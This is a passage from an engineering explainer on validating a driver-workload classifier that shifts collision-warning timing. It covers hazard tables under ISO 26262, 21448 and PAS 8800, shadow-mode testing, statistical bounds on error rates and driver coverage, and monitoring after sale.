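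ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test a model. For a workload classifier, the manufacturer would have to explain what the labels measure, show that the data covers the people who will drive the car, and report results on drivers and days not in the training data.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Standard | Protection |
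|---|---|---|---|
| The warning comes too late | A software fault changes the threshold in the wrong direction | ISO 26262 | A separate check allows only changes of 0 to 0.2 seconds earlier |
| The early setting stays on | The estimate freezes at "high" | ISO 26262 | The car discards any estimate more than a few seconds old |
| Needless warnings in certain places | Changing light affects the pupils | ISO 21448 | Road tests in tunnels, low sun and flickering shade |
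| The driver relies on the warning | The driver learns to expect it | ISO 21448 | Long trials that measure whether drivers look away more |
| The system works badly for some people | The training data included few older drivers | ISO/PAS 8800 | Separate results for each age group |

The separate check in the first row is the most important limit on what the classifier can do. It can be a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a neural network. However wrong the classifier is, it can't delay a warning or change its timing by more than 0.2 seconds. The classifier also has no control over the brakes or steering.

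Standard timing is the safe default, and the car should use it whenever the estimate is "low", "unknown" or out of date. A "low" estimate must never cancel the earlier warning for a driver who looks away, because someone gazing at a field may have plenty of spare capacity and still not see the car ahead.

These limits also make classification errors much less harmful. Suppose the standard system gives one needless collision warning every 50 hours, and keeping the early setting always on would raise that rate by a quarter. The classifier in the earlier example rates workload as high about 22 times in 120, so the early setting would be on about 18% of the time. It would add 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.18, or 0.0009, needless warnings an hour, which is about one every 1,100 hours. The true rate would probably be higher, because drivers are often busiest in heavy traffic, where close approaches are also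 most common.

The manufacturer must also explain why it doesn't warn everyone 200 milliseconds earlier instead. In this example, earlier warnings would add one needless warning every 200 hours and would help every loaded driver, including those the classifier misses. The manufacturer should leave the classifier out, however safe it is, unless its warnings prevent more harm per needless warning than the simpler approach does.

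### Testing without intervening

Before the car acts on the workload estimate, the manufacturer can run the classifier in the background, which is often called shadow mode. The collision warning keeps its standard timing, and the car records each time the early setting would have given a warning but the standard setting didn't. If the driver was already braking or the car ahead was turning off the road, the extra warning would probably have been needless.

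This tests the classifier with real weather, passengers and roads without letting its mistakes affect anyone. It also shows how often the estimate is "unknown" and whether some drivers are rated "high" for most of every trip. It can't supply true workload labels, though, so the manufacturer would still need a smaller study in which drivers report their workload or do a detection-response task.

Background testing also can't show how people respond to the new warnings. Drivers might brake sooner, look down at the dashboard to see what is wrong, or start ignoring the sound. The manufacturer would have to test the earlier warning with drivers on a track and then with a small group on the road. It should compare these drivers with drivers who get standard timing and with drivers who always get the earlier timing.

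### How many hours and drivers are enough?

Suppose the system runs for a long time without causing harm. The manufacturer first has to define a harmful error, such as an early warning that results from a wrong estimate and makes the driver brake hard with another car close behind. If such errors happen independently at a rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

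r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

With 300,000 hours and no harmful error, r is about 1 in 100,000 hours. Ten test cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to reach that total. A thousand customers, each driving 300 hours a year, could reach it in one year. If one harmful error occurred, the manufacturer would need about 474,000 hours to support the same claim.

Even that bound may not be low enough. A million cars driven 300 hours a year each would cover 300 million hours, and a rate of one harmful error per 100,000 hours would mean 3,000 harmful errors a year. The true rate could be far lower, but the test couldn't show that.

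The same formula shows the limits of a short test. Euro NCAP suggests measuring false alerts over 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving. Sixty hours without a false alert would be just enough to support a rate of 0.05 an hour. But 200 hours without an error would only support a rate of 0.015 an hour, which is 15 times the rate Euro NCAP suggests for wrongly judging a driver unresponsive.

The hours also have to be independent, and hours from the same driver rarely are. If the classifier misreads one woman's pulse, it will probably do so every day. A common approximation for the number of effective hours is

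effective hours = total hours / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of hours from each driver and ρ is the correlation between hours from the same driver. With 1,000 drivers, 300 hours each and a ρ of just 0.01, the 300,000 hours are worth about 75,000. The bound then rises to about 1 in 25,000 hours.

The manufacturer also needs to know what share of drivers the system fails. If it fails a share q of all drivers, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers include none of them is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the following limits:

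| Drivers tested without a failure | Share of drivers it could still fail |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A study of 60 drivers is larger than many in this field, but if the company sold a million cars with one regular driver each, the result would still be consistent with the system failing about 49,000 of those drivers. The 299 drivers in the last row are also relevant to ISO 26262, which gives a controllability rating of 1 to hazards that at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid.

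Results for small groups are even less certain. If only six of the sixty drivers were over 70, the system could work for all six and still fail for up to 39% of people that age. The manufacturer could recruit more older drivers or keep the function off for people its data doesn't cover, but the second option would require the car to have a way to identify them.

More hours of driving can't make up for too few drivers. Sixty people driving 5,000 hours each would supply 300,000 hours, but the data would cover only sixty people's pulses, eyesight and habits.

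### After the cars are sold

A manufacturer can first turn the system on in a few thousand randomly chosen cars and leave the rest on standard timing for several months. The random choice makes the comparison fair, and nobody loses a warning they would otherwise have had. Crashes will probably be too rare to compare, but the manufacturer can compare hard braking and very close approaches, which are more common.

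The manufacturer should also track how often the estimate is "high" or "unknown", how often drivers brake after an early warning, and how many drivers switch the function off. It needs these figures for each car model and software version, because a new camera or seat could change the signals. It should decide in advance which results would make it suspend early warnings. For example, if early warnings not followed by braking doubled after an update, the cars could return to standard warning timing until engineers found the cause.

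Updates also weaken the original evidence. The 300,000 hours are evidence only for the version that ran during them, and a retrained model may make different mistakes. Engineers could test the new version on old recordings, but this requires raw signals that customers' cars should be deleting. Paid volunteers who agree to longer storage could provide the recordings instead.

A personal model creates this problem in every car because it changes as it learns about its driver. The manufacturer can't test each version for thousands of hours, but it could limit what the model may learn. For example, it could keep the resting heart rate in a driver's profile between 45 and 100 beats per minute, and test the system at both limits. If a profile reached either limit, the car would go back to standard timing.
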